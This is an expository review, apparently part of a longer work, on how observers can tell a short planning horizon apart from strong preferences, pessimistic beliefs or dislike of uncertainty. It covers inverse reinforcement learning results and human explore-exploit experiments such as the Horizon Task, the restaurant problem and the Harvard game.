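An observer who knows an agent's discount function may still be unable to tell whether the agent's preference is strong. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. They assume the observer has unlimited data and knows both the discount function and how noisy the agent's choices are. Their results cover hyperbolic discounting and look-ahead bounds as well as ordinary discounting.

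When discounting is not exponential, an agent's plans may change over time, so Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A *resolute* agent follows its original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent joins but then doesn't exercise. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never joins.

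For all three kinds, Skalse and Abate prove that the record can leave too many possible rewards to predict what the agent would do with a different discount function. For example, an agent with γ = 0.5 may have to choose between a sure reward of 5 now and an unfamiliar option. That option might be worth 4 now, or nothing now and 8 at the next step. The agent values it at 4 in both cases, so it takes the sure 5. A patient agent would refuse the option in the first case and take it in the second. The definition of a strong preference depends on what a patient agent would do, so the observer cannot tell whether this preference is strong.

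This problem arises in almost any environment if the two discount functions weight the next step differently. An agent that looks two steps ahead and a patient agent both give the next reward full weight, so for that pair Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem arises in some environments.

### Several agents with the same goal

Observing several agents can help if they want the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that experts share a reward function and an environment but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, intensive-care doctors may agree about what is good for a patient but differ in how quickly they take the patient off a ventilator.

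Each extra expert adds one discount factor and one set of long-term values to the unknowns, but the expert's choice probabilities also add an equation for every action in every state. The number of equations therefore grows faster than the number of unknowns. Yao and colleagues simulated three experts in each of three small environments and tried combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. No reward function was compatible with any combination except the true one.

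With two experts, by contrast, every pair of discount factors tested in the simplest environment was compatible with some reward function. About 40 per cent of those reward functions led to large errors on new tasks, so fitting the experts' behaviour perfectly did little to rule out a wrong answer.

The three-expert result is encouraging, but it comes from exact policies in small simulated environments. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values. The assumption of a shared reward is also strong here. If one user keeps choosing chocolate and another tries champagne, an observer who assumes they have the same tastes has already ruled out a strong preference as the reason for the difference.

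### Agents that are still learning

The methods above require the agent's state as an input, and a learning agent's state includes its current beliefs, which the record does not show. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who is still learning what is good. They assume throughout that the discount factor is 1 and consider two kinds of learner.

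A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall from the best fixed option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who sees only the learner's choices can do almost as well by treating the latest one as the best option. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss this way is at most 1 more than the learner's. But the observer cannot learn how much better the preferred option is, or even distinguish a strong preference from indifference. A learner that always picks the same option has no regret whether all options are equally good or only that one has any value.

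The other kind of learner chooses better-looking options more often, and its estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can therefore infer differences in reward from how often the learner chooses each option. If it chooses one option 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, their rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, in units that depend on how noisy its choices are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer's average error can shrink towards zero as the record grows, but their guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every option.

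Neither result helps detect a short horizon. The greedy learners in the previous section can stay with the worse option forever, losing a little on every round, so they do not meet the no-regret condition. An observer who assumes this condition will mistake such a learner's habit for its true preference.

### Human judges and learned biases

People often explain one another's choices without any of this mathematics. Evans and colleagues tested whether inferences from their model of planning, which allows for temptation and false beliefs, match people's judgments. In one experiment, 120 people saw maps of a walker choosing where to eat, starting with two outings that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. One group then saw the walker take the shortest route toward the café and stop at a doughnut shop on the way. The other group saw the walker take a longer route that avoided the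 shop.

The judges rated several explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation was rated highest in the first case and avoiding it highest in the second, ahead of wanting variety, liking doughnuts or enjoying a long walk. For the walker who stopped, the model inferred either that the choice was very noisy or that the walker had failed to foresee the temptation. If the walker had failed to foresee it, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to have resisted them.

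This agreement shows that the model captures how people interpret such behaviour, but not that their interpretation is right, because there was no real walker with known motives to check against. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when people agree about others' preferences and mistakes, they must share assumptions that did not come from observation. A system that copies human judgements takes on those assumptions too.

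Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to reproduce a simulated person's planning. To separate planning from reward, they either included tasks with known rewards or started from a planner close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network outweighed the gain. They recommended combining data with knowledge of human biases.

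Later work has refined those assumptions but still needs them. Chan and colleagues measured the loss from assuming the wrong planner, and Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) modelled systematic departures from good planning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that such methods generally assume a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that economics and machine learning have arrived at similar models, and that both still face the problem that many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

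A record of past choices can still have useful applications. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A route recommender can succeed without identifying why drivers choose as they do, provided that future trips resemble past ones. But an observer who wants to know what a user would choose with a longer horizon may be asking about a situation the record doesn't contain.

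### What an experimenter can add

In everyday records, the changes that would distinguish the explanations are rare or happen together. For instance, a worker who gets a longer contract may also get better tools. An experimenter can change one thing at a time. The table shows this approach for the six agents from the chocolate task, all of which refuse the second option when there are ten trials. Each row changes only what it lists.

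| Change to the task | Agents that now choose the second option |
|---|---|
| There are 22 trials | All except the two with a short horizon |
| The second option is certain to yield a reward of 12 | All except the one with a strong preference |
| The agent learns that the chance of champagne is 0.3 | Only the one with a pessimistic belief |
| Changing options is free | Only the one with a switching cost |
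| The agent learns that the second option holds champagne | All six |

Extending the task changes the future without changing the present, as Abbring and Daljord's method requires. The pessimistic agent starts to explore when there are 20 trials, while the agent that dislikes uncertainty and the agent with a switching cost both start when there are 11. The sure reward of 12 removes the uncertainty and the need to plan, so it tests how much the agent values chocolate. The agent that dislikes uncertainty responds to the longer task and to the sure reward, but not to learning the odds or to free switching. Revealing the champagne shows what each agent prefers when fully informed, but not why it refused before.

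Knowing when an agent's choices will end is especially useful because the agent has no future to consider on the last trial, so its choice there depends only on present rewards. Abbring and Daljord show that at most one discount factor fits the last two choices, provided that rewards stay the same and the agent's choices or prospects differ between the two trials.

Real agents are harder to classify than the six in the table. One may be both slightly pessimistic and slightly short-sighted, in which case correcting its beliefs may not be enough to make it explore. The experimenter may need to combine several changes, choose the questions that best distinguish between the remaining explanations, or ask the agent what it expects from the untried option.

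## Experiments that change how many choices remain

The most direct test for a short horizon is to change the number of choices that remain while keeping everything else the same. This is difficult in an ordinary bandit task because the agent's knowledge grows as the number of trials left falls. An agent that explores less towards the end may be responding to what it has learned or to how few trials remain. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) separated the two with a design called the Horizon Task in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*.

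### The Horizon Task

Participants play many short games, each with two new slot machines. Each play earns between 1 and 100 points. A machine's rewards vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two averages differ by 4 to 30 points. Participants know that one machine is always better on average and that they should earn as many points as they can.

For the first four trials of a game, the computer assigns the machine the participant plays. Depending on the game, the participant sees either one payout from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. The participant then makes either one free choice or six. The display shows the length of the game from the start and keeps all earlier payouts in view.

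The design measures two kinds of exploration. *Directed exploration* means choosing an option because it will yield information. In the 1-against-3 games, participants who explore this way choose the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain than when one remains. *Random exploration* means trying options through random variation in choice. In the 2-against-2 games, neither machine is more informative, so the measure is how much more often participants pick the machine with the lower average so far when they have six choices left instead of one.

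The main analysis uses only the first free choice, when the long and short games offer the same information and differ only in how many choices remain. After that, participants' own choices determine what they know. They mostly play the machine that has paid better, so the less familiar machine is usually also the one that looks worse, and an observer can't tell whether they avoid it because it is unfamiliar or because it has paid less. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) found that the correlation between having the higher average and having more plays was about zero at the first free choice, then rose quickly.

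### What the subtraction removes

Wilson and colleagues fitted a model in which the log odds of choosing the less familiar machine are

(ΔR + A) / σ,

apart from any preference for the left or right side of the screen. ΔR is the less familiar machine's average payout so far minus the other machine's. A is the *information bonus*, the number of points by which the participant favours the less familiar machine. The decision noise, σ, is larger when choices depend less on the points.

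With one choice left, information about the machines is useless, because the next game has new ones. Any bonus then reflects the participant's attitude to uncertainty, u, which is negative for someone who dislikes it. With six choices left, the bonus is u + e, where e is the extra value of information that the participant can still use. Subtracting the first bonus from the second leaves e. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* gives this reason for using the one-choice games as a baseline.

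The subtraction also helps with pessimistic beliefs. Suppose someone expects machines to pay 30 on average when the true figure is 50, and gives this expectation as much weight as one observed payout. The expectation then makes up half of their estimate for a machine they have seen once and a quarter for a machine they have seen three times. The estimates are too low by 10 and 5 points, so the less familiar machine seems 5 points worse than it should. In a single condition, this looks just like a dislike of uncertainty. Zajkowski and colleagues found the same trade-off between expected payout and information bonus in their own model, but a fixed error of this kind cancels out when they compare the two horizons.

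Comparing short and long games does not cancel out an attitude that changes with the horizon. Someone who hates not knowing might avoid the less familiar machine when no choices remain afterward, but choose it early in a long game to get the uncertainty over with, and so look far-sighted.

Comparing raw percentages instead of bonuses can also make extra decision noise look like directed exploration. Take a participant who dislikes uncertainty, with a bonus of −8 points in both short and long games, and who sees two machines with equal averages. With decision noise of 8 in short games, they choose the less familiar machine 27 per cent of the time. If the noise doubles in long games, they choose it 38 per cent of the time, even though the bonus hasn't changed.

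### What people do in it

Both kinds of exploration increased with the horizon in the original experiment. When six choices remained, 25 of the 30 participants analyzed had a larger information bonus and 28 made noisier choices. The average increase in the bonus was about 0.9 times its standard deviation across participants, a large effect. With six choices left, people chose the less familiar machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. Their bonus was larger than a perfect planner's, so as a group they showed no sign of exploring too little. The noise in their choices was not optimal, since a perfect planner's choices would have none.

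Zajkowski and colleagues found evidence that the two kinds of exploration depend on partly different brain systems. They used magnetic stimulation to suppress activity in an area at the front of the brain. The information bonus with six choices left fell by about 4.8 points, while decision noise did not clearly change. Counting every departure from the usual option as exploration therefore mixes a process that depends on planning with one that may not.

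### Do impatient people explore less?

If low directed exploration is a sign of impatience, people who discount steeply in other settings should show less of it. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*. In their study, 82 students played the Horizon Task and answered a questionnaire about choosing between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Steeper discounting was associated with less directed exploration (r = −0.30) but had almost no relationship with random exploration (r = 0.04).

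However, the correlation came from the condition with one choice left, where theory predicts that discounting won't affect how often people choose the less familiar machine. Steep discounters chose it more often in that condition (r = 0.35). Theory also predicts that they will choose it less often when six choices remain, but discounting was unrelated to choosing it then (r = −0.01).

The score for directed exploration is the six-choice percentage minus the one-choice percentage, so these two correlations produce the overall result. Weighting each by the spread of the scores gives

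(−0.01 × 0.143 − 0.35 × 0.145) / 0.176 = −0.30.

The steep discounters scored low because they favored the less familiar machine when information was useless. They did not avoid it when information was useful, so an observer who watched only the long games could not have told who was impatient.

Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that steep discounters also enjoy risk. That would draw them to the less familiar machine in both short and long games, but in long games their impatience would cancel out this effect. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure risk-taking. If so, how often a person explores depends on at least two traits whose effects can mask each other.

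The time scales also make a direct link unlikely. The questionnaire's delays ran from 7 to 186 days, and the steepest discounter in the sample had a rate of 0.25 per day. At that rate, a reward one minute away keeps 99.98 per cent of its value. A participant who ignores points a few choices away must have some other reason, such as a short look-ahead or little interest in the task.

The students' response to the horizon was also weak. They chose the less familiar machine in 51.5 per cent of short games and 54.9 per cent of long ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.084), and only 47 of the 82 students changed in the expected direction. Individual scores are noisy in such a task. For someone who chooses each machine about half the time, the standard error of the difference is about 71/√n percentage points, where n is the number of relevant games of each length. Reducing it to 5 points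 takes 200 games of each length, which is a lot for a person but not for an AI system.

### Choosing restaurants

The optimal policy in the Horizon Task is hard to calculate. Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019) used a simpler task, in which a visitor spends a known number of days in a city and picks a restaurant each day. A restaurant's rating never changes and one visit reveals it, so the visitor should either return to the best restaurant so far or try a new one. The optimal policy depends only on the best rating so far and the number of days left.

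Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, give an exact solution for ratings that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They found it in notes that the physicist Richard Feynman made in the 1970s. Suppose that n nights remain, including tonight, and the best rating so far is b. Returning every night yields nb. Trying one new restaurant yields ½ tonight on average, and the better of the two restaurants then averages (1 + b²)/2 on each of the other n − 1 nights. These totals are equal when

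b = √n / (√n + 1).

A visitor whose best rating is below this threshold should try somewhere new. The calculation only needs to consider one more try because the threshold falls each night, so a visitor who is at the threshold tonight will be above it tomorrow. The threshold is 0.50 on the last night, 0.73 with seven nights left and 0.84 with 28. A visitor who plans for one night at a time always uses 0.50. One who settles for a rating of 0.6 with seven nights left is planning for at most two nights, if they want high ratings, know how ratings vary and don't mind uncertainty.

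Christian and colleagues gave a task of this kind to 2,520 people. Each person saw 84 sample ratings from one of four distributions, then made a single visit of 7, 14 or 28 nights. In many of the games, the experimenters secretly capped the ratings of new restaurants for part of the visit. Without the cap, almost everyone would have found a good restaurant early, leaving few informative choices near the end.

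People explored less as their visits went on, and they earned close to the best possible total. But their thresholds fell linearly with the *proportion* of nights remaining, apart from some extra exploration in the first few nights. Song, Bnaya and Ma's results had suggested the same pattern. Under the optimal policy, a visitor with seven nights left would behave the same on a seven-night visit as in the last week of a 28-night visit, but people set a much higher standard on the shorter visit.

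For a longer visit, the optimal threshold on the first night is higher, but the threshold in the straight-line model of people's choices is slightly lower. An experimenter who compares only first choices could therefore conclude that people ignore the future, even though they respond to the approaching end of every visit.

### Options that the agent has never tried

In the Horizon Task, participants have seen each machine pay out at least once. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* (Dubois and Hauser, 2022) included options with no previous results. In this study, 580 people picked apples from one of three trees and had either one pick or six. With one pick, they chose an unknown tree 37 per cent of the time and the best-looking tree 52 per cent. With six, their first pick was an unknown tree 46 per cent of the time and the best-looking tree 42 per cent. They earned less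 on the first of six picks than on a single pick, but more on average over all six, so exploring helped. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports the same shift in another group.

Dubois and Hauser also found that more impulsive people did more of the kind of random exploration that ignores what the options are worth. Impulsiveness can therefore make someone try more things, which is another reason not to equate sticking to a known option with impatience.

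In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues gave people and rats a choice between a known option and an unknown one. In the human version, each of two machines pays a fixed whole number of points from 1 to 5. One instructed play reveals the value of one machine, and the player then has 1, 2, 5 or 10 free choices. If all five values are equally likely, the restaurant argument also gives the best policy here.

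| Known machine pays | When a patient player tries the other machine |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Always |
| 3 | If at least two choices remain |
| 4 | If at least seven choices remain |
| 5 | Never |

A longer game can therefore change a patient player's choice only when the known machine pays 3 or 4. When it pays 1 or 2, even a player who looks only one step ahead tries the other machine. When it pays 5, the other machine can't pay more, so patience makes no difference.

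The 40 participants in the analysis explored only slightly more in longer games, trying the unknown machine in 70, 72 and 74 per cent of games with 2, 5 and 10 choices respectively. A patient player would do so in 60, 60 and 80 per cent. People explored more than they needed to in the shorter games, and increased their exploration too little when the number of choices rose from five to ten. Some may not have looked seven steps ahead, and some may have tried the unknown machine out of curiosity, however long the game was.

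The rats moved between feeders in a circular arena. One feeder gave a known amount of sugar water, from 0 to 5 drops, and the other gave an unknown amount. The rats sensibly tried the unknown feeder more often when the known one gave nothing (about 95 per cent of the time) than when it gave five drops (28 per cent). Wang and colleagues first tested different horizons on different days and found no clear effect. When they put games with one and six free choices in the same session, four rats tried the unknown feeder *less* often in the longer games.

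Neither patience nor myopia predicts this reversal. A patient rat should explore more in the longer games when the known feeder gives three drops, and otherwise make the same choices. A myopic rat should not respond to the horizon. Wang and colleagues considered whether the rats were reacting to how often the rewards changed, since short games bring new rewards more often. In a control experiment with random rewards on every trial, the rats explored more, but their choices also became noisier, which had not happened when only the horizon changed. The researchers concluded that changeable rewards alone could not explain the reversal, but the control is not decisive because random rewards on every trial may affect rats differently from frequent new games.

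The reversal shows that a signal that the game will be long can change how much an agent explores, even if the agent isn't planning. An experimenter who sees more exploration should therefore check whether the agent later uses what it learned, as Dubois and Hauser's participants used what they learned.

### Fitting models without changing the horizon

Other researchers keep the horizon fixed and test which model best predicts people's choices. In *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments*, Gans, Knox and Croson (2007) had 373 participants choose repeatedly between two decks of cards and paid them 10 cents for each winning card. Participants knew that every trial had a 1 per cent chance of being the last, which gives the same best policy as a discount factor of 0.99. The model based on the Gittins index, which gives that best policy, predicted people's choices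 worst. Simpler models, including myopic ones, did better, and different models suited different groups of people.

These results don't establish that most people are myopic. The chance of stopping was constant, so participants could always expect about 100 more trials, and the experiment didn't test whether they would respond to a change in that number. The Gittins model also assumes perfect learning, and may have failed because people forget or misjudge the evidence. Differences in belief can look like differences in patience, as in the tool example. Gans and colleagues told everyone that each deck had won two of three earlier plays, but people may still have drawn different conclusions from that.

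Earlier studies show that people's failure to experiment enough can be interpreted in more than one way. Horowitz (1973) and Meyer and Shi (1995) found that people chose more myopically than they should. Anderson (2001) also found too little experimentation, but attributed it to risk aversion.

Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, analysed choices by 451 people, each of whom played 20 games with four options and 15 trials per game. The policy that best predicted these choices, called the *knowledge gradient*, picks the option with the highest value of

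expected reward now + (number of later trials × expected gain per trial from one more observation).

Zhang and Yu describe the knowledge-gradient policy as partly myopic. Like the update-myopic agent described earlier, it counts all future rewards, so it doesn't have a short horizon in the usual sense. Suppose the familiar option is worth 0.5, the alternative is worth an expected 0.4, and trying the alternative would improve later choices by an average of 0.03 per trial. The policy tries the alternative if at least four trials will follow, whereas an agent that considers only the next reward never tries it.

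The good fit is some evidence that people look ahead, but that evidence is limited because the games had a fixed length. People who explore less as they learn, without counting the remaining trials, might make many of the same choices. A stronger test would fit each model to games of one length and compare how well the models predict people's choices in games of another length.

### What a flat response means

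An agent that makes the same choices however many trials remain may have a short horizon. Or it may not have noticed how many remain, may not believe what it was told, or may not find adjusting its choices worth the effort. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports that, in the Horizon Task, the amount of directed exploration was unrelated to how many points a player earned. A participant who ignores the horizon in that task may therefore lose no points.

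A very strong preference also produces a flat response, as in the ten-trial chocolate task. Rearranging the restaurant formula shows that a patient visitor with a favourite worth b tries somewhere new only if the number of nights left is greater than

(b / (1 − b))².

That takes 17 nights if the favourite is worth 0.8, 82 if it is worth 0.9 and 362 if it is worth 0.95. In an experiment with visits of up to 28 nights, a patient visitor with a favourite worth 0.9 would look myopic. If the favourite is better than anything else in the city, no visit is long enough to distinguish a patient visitor from a myopic one. A severe dislike of uncertainty or a very pessimistic belief can also push the switch beyond the longest horizon in the experiment.

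Laboratory tasks reduce this problem because the experimenter sets the payouts and can make the options nearly equal. Outside the laboratory, the experimenter usually doesn't know how much the agent values the known option, but can make it less attractive. In the chocolate task, the experimenter could charge for each chocolate and find the price at which the agent first tries the other option, once with one trial remaining and once with ten.

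For the patient agent with c = 18, the charge must exceed 12 when one trial remains but only 1.8 when ten remain. For the agent with c = 10 that looks one step ahead, it must exceed 4 in both cases. A stronger liking for chocolate raises both thresholds by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

The size of that difference depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its horizon. If the patient agent thought champagne had a probability of only 0.05, the charges would be 17 and 11.1, and the difference would shrink from 10.2 to 5.9. If the charge is the same for both lengths, the agent is either looking only one step ahead or ignoring the number of remaining trials for some other reason, such as not believing it.

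## Tasks in which information or reward arrives late

Adding trials to a task gives an agent longer to use what it learns. An experimenter can also delay when the agent can start using it by holding back the result of a try. This works even in a task with no last trial.

### Delaying the result of a try

Suppose the chocolate task goes on forever and the agent discounts by γ per trial. With probability p, the untried option yields a prize worth V every time; otherwise it always yields nothing. A prize counts on the trial when the agent wins it, but the agent learns the result only d trials later. In the meantime, the agent goes back to the known option, worth c, because a second try before the result arrives would give up as much expected reward as the first and reveal nothing more.

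If c is above pV, a try has an expected cost of c − pV now. With no delay, the agent can act on the result from the next trial. With a delay of d, it has to wait until d + 1 trials from now. It then has a probability p of gaining V − c on that trial and on every later one, and those trials have a total weight of γ^(d+1) + γ^(d+2) + … = γ^(d+1)/(1 − γ). Trying therefore pays when

γ^(d+1) × p(V − c)/(1 − γ) > c − pV.

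Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, calls the two parts of such a comparison future and immediate expected value. He notes that a model with an endless future and no discounting is insensitive to finite delays. The formula gives the same result, because its left side grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A sufficiently patient agent therefore tries the option whatever the delay, provided the prize is better than what it has.

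With V = 20 and p = 0.3, as before, and c = 10, a try loses 4 on average now and brings an expected gain of 3 on each later trial. An agent with γ = 0.9 tries if the delay is 18 trials or less, and one with γ = 0.7 tries if it is 1 trial or less. An agent with γ = 0.5 never tries, even if it sees the result at once.

The longest acceptable delay still depends on taste as well as patience. For c = 15, the loss rises to 9 and the gain falls to 1.5 per trial, so an agent with γ = 0.9 refuses any delay longer than 3. The limit is the same for an agent with c = 10 and γ = 0.77, and for one with c = 10 and γ = 0.9 that gives the champagne only a 12 per cent chance.

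To separate these agents, the experimenter has to vary the stakes as well as the delay. For example, the experimenter can charge a fee for the try and find the most the agent will pay at each delay. This maximum fee equals the left side of the inequality minus the right side.

| Agent | Highest fee, no delay | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 | Second drop ÷ first drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 15, γ = 0.9, p = 0.3 | 4.50 | 3.15 | 1.94 | 0.90 |
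| c = 10, γ = 0.77, p = 0.3 | 6.04 | 3.73 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| c = 10, γ = 0.9, p = 0.12 | 3.20 | 2.12 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

The last column equals the discount factor. The immediate cost c − pV and any fixed dislike of uncertainty are the same at every delay, so subtracting one fee from another cancels them. Dividing one drop by the other cancels the factor p(V − c). If an agent refuses even a free try, the experimenter can instead measure the smallest payment that gets it to try. The agent with c = 10 and γ = 0.5 would need payments of 1.00, 2.50 and 3.25, and the ratio of the changes is again 0.5.

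The pattern of fees can also distinguish discounting from a look-ahead bound. For an agent with a bound, the fee drops by the same amount for each extra trial of delay until the result arrives too late to matter within the bound, and then stops changing. A fee that never changes fits both an agent that looks only one step ahead and an agent that thinks the prize is no better than chocolate. The method also assumes that the agent believes the announced delay and does not mind waiting for news. If it dislikes each extra trial of not knowing, it will seem to discount differently from how it really does.

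### Choices that lower later rewards

Psychologists have studied a similar conflict between present and future rewards since Richard Herrnstein's work on what he called *melioration*, the tendency to choose whatever is more rewarding at the moment, even if it makes later rewards worse. In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) ran a standard test of melioration called the Harvard game.

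Twelve students each chose between two buttons 800 times. Each choice won either 2 cents or nothing. If n is the number of times the student picked the long-term button in the previous ten choices, the chances of winning were

long-term button: (2/3) × (n/10)

short-term button: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n/10).

Pressing the short-term button instead of the long-term one always adds one third to the chance of winning on the current choice. But each press of the long-term button adds one fifteenth to the chance of winning on each of the next ten choices, whichever buttons the student then presses. These gains add up to two thirds, twice the immediate loss. Pressing only the long-term button wins $10.67 on average, compared with $5.33 for pressing only the short-term button.

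With these numbers, a fully informed player who discounts future rewards prefers the short-term button if γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰ is less than 5, which means a γ below about 0.87 per choice. A player who looks ahead only a fixed number of choices prefers it if that number is less than six, counting the current choice. Sims and colleagues paid the students at the end of a session of about 45 minutes, so no choice brought the money sooner, and ordinary impatience for cash is a poor explanation for choosing the short-term button. A short look-ahead or the small immediate pleasure of winning is more plausible.

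The students pressed the long-term button on 46.4 per cent of trials and earned $7.72 on average. Seven of the twelve favoured the short-term button more than chance would explain, and three favoured the long-term one. The group as a whole did not improve over the 800 trials.

Sims and colleagues argue that a rational learner with the same experience would have chosen in much the same way as the students, whereas earlier researchers often took such results as evidence of impulsiveness. The students knew only that their winnings depended on their choices and would come to between about $5 and $11. They had to discover how many past choices mattered, which features of those choices were relevant, and what the chances were in each case. Ten choices can form 1,024 different sequences, and nothing on the screen indicated that only the number of long-term presses mattered.

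Sims and colleagues built a Bayesian model to find out what the students could have learned. The model had no built-in preference among windows of 0 to 10 past choices, and they gave it each student's actual choices and results. After 400 trials, the model estimated that always pressing the long-term button was the *worst* strategy for about half of the students. Its estimates also predicted behaviour. For most of the experiment, the advantage it inferred for the long-term button correlated with how often a student pressed that button over the next 100 trials, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9.

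This comparison could be circular, since students who rarely pressed a button would have little evidence in its favour. Sims and colleagues therefore let the model make its own choices, and it too came to favour the short-term button. When the buttons were picked at random, the model needed more than 20,000 trials to identify the long-term button as better. A person would need almost 24 hours to complete that many trials.

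Learning is slow partly because random choices rarely produce very different histories. If a student picks each button half the time, n usually stays between 3 and 7, so the chance of winning with a given button varies by only about a quarter. The student also sees only a win or a loss on each trial. Long runs on one button make the effect much easier to see. In the simulations, a learner that repeated its previous choice three times out of four learned the true pattern in roughly the time the experiment lasted.

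This also suggests another explanation for Otto and colleagues' (2012) finding that more impulsive people favour the short-term button. Impulsive people may switch more often, and so have less chance to discover the long-term effect, even if they care about it as much as anyone else.

The model does not account for the hint about possible winnings, from which a student earning at a rate of $7 could have inferred that a better strategy existed. Its results also depend on its prior, and Sims and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to expect simple increasing relationships, which should help them in this game. Hints about the rules have made people choose the long-term option more often in several studies, but have never eliminated melioration. The argument still shows that melioration is not sufficient evidence of a short horizon, though horizons may play a part.

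A better test is to make the consequences easier to learn without changing them. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, did this with a task in which people choose between two robots that produce oxygen on Mars. One robot always produces more now, but using it reduces what both will produce later. Visual cues to the system's current state helped people resist the short-term option. The cues gave people no new reason to care about the future, so the improvement suggests that part of their difficulty was understanding the task. But cues may also make planning easier by reducing what people have to remember, so this test cannot separate a mistaken belief from a short look-ahead caused by limited memory. Sims and colleagues cite evidence that occupying people's working memory with a second task makes them favour immediate rewards more.

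More information can lead to worse choices. In *You don't want to know what you're missing* (2010), Otto and Love told people after each choice what reward the other option would have given. This made them much worse at maximising their long-term rewards, because it drew attention to the immediate advantage of the short-term option. An experimenter who wants to correct an agent's beliefs should therefore show how choices affect later rewards, as well as the immediate reward from each option.

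Melioration tasks largely rule out a strong preference, since both buttons pay in the same money and the experimenter sets the amounts. Dislike of uncertainty is also an unlikely explanation, because people soon have plenty of experience with both buttons. A short horizon and a pessimistic belief about the long-term strategy both remain possible. Someone may know both buttons well and still underestimate how much they would earn by pressing the long-term one fifty times in a row.

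### Options that overtake each other

In the Harvard game, people have to discover the rules while they play. *The Nature of Belief-Directed Exploratory Choice in Human Decision-Making* (Knox, Otto and colleagues, 2012) used the Leapfrog task, whose simpler rules make it possible to calculate the best policy. One option starts at 10 points and the other at 20. On each trial there is a fixed chance that the lower option permanently rises by 20, which puts it 10 points ahead. Players see only the payoff of the option they choose, so the other may have moved ahead unnoticed. They were paid according to how often they chose the better option, regardless of their total points.

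The study compared three models of the players. In the simplest, players assume that each option is still worth what it was when they last chose it. In the second, players update their beliefs even when they see nothing change, as a driver might expect a traffic light last seen red to have turned green after ten seconds. They then choose the option that is probably worth more now. In the third, players have the same beliefs but also consider how checking the other option would improve their later choices. All three models allow for some noise in people's choices.

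The second model described people best. They understood that the longer they neglected an option, the more likely it was to have moved ahead, but their choices did not reflect the future value of finding out whether it had. *Dynamics of decision making* (Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues, 2014), a collection that reprints the study, likewise concludes that people failed to consider the long-term value of the information.

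A calculation shows how the second and third models differ. In the version of the task in *Exploratory Decision-Making as a Function of Lifelong Experience, Not Cognitive Decline*, people played 200 trials with a jump probability of 0.075. Suppose a player who knows this probability has just confirmed that option A is ahead and keeps choosing it. Only the lower option can jump, so as long as A's payoff stays the same, either neither option has jumped or B has jumped once. After 13 unchanged payoffs, B is more likely than A to be ahead on the next trial, so a myopic player switches. A player who cares about later choices should check B sooner. Checking after five unchanged payoffs makes about 73 per cent of choices correct in the long run, compared with about 67 per cent for the myopic player.

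A myopic player therefore explores regularly in this task, so the relevant measure is how early the player checks, which depends on beliefs as well as foresight. A myopic player who thought that jumps happened on 17 to 20 per cent of trials would also check after five unchanged payoffs, while a far-sighted player who thought jumps were rare would check late and look myopic. Knox and colleagues estimated each player's belief about the jump rate along with the noise in their choices, but had to infer both from the same behaviour. Asking players how often they thought the options jumped would provide a separate measure of that belief.

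The Leapfrog task rules out a strong preference as an explanation, because players earn money only for being right about which option is ahead. It also removes most of the effect of disliking uncertainty, because choosing A is a bet that A is ahead and choosing B is a bet that it isn't, so the player is equally unsure of both. A player might still prefer A because its point value is familiar, even though points do not affect payment. The main alternative explanation to a short horizon is a mistaken belief about how often the options jump.

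### Sampling that earns nothing

In the tasks above, every choice brings both a reward and some information. An *observe-or-bet* task separates them. Tversky and Edwards used one in 1966, and *Information versus reward in a changing world* (Navarro and Newell, 2014) adapted it for a changing environment. On each trial, a machine turns on either a blue or a red light, with one colour more likely than the other. The player can observe the light and earn nothing, or bet on a colour. A correct bet earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, but the player doesn't find out which until the end of the game.

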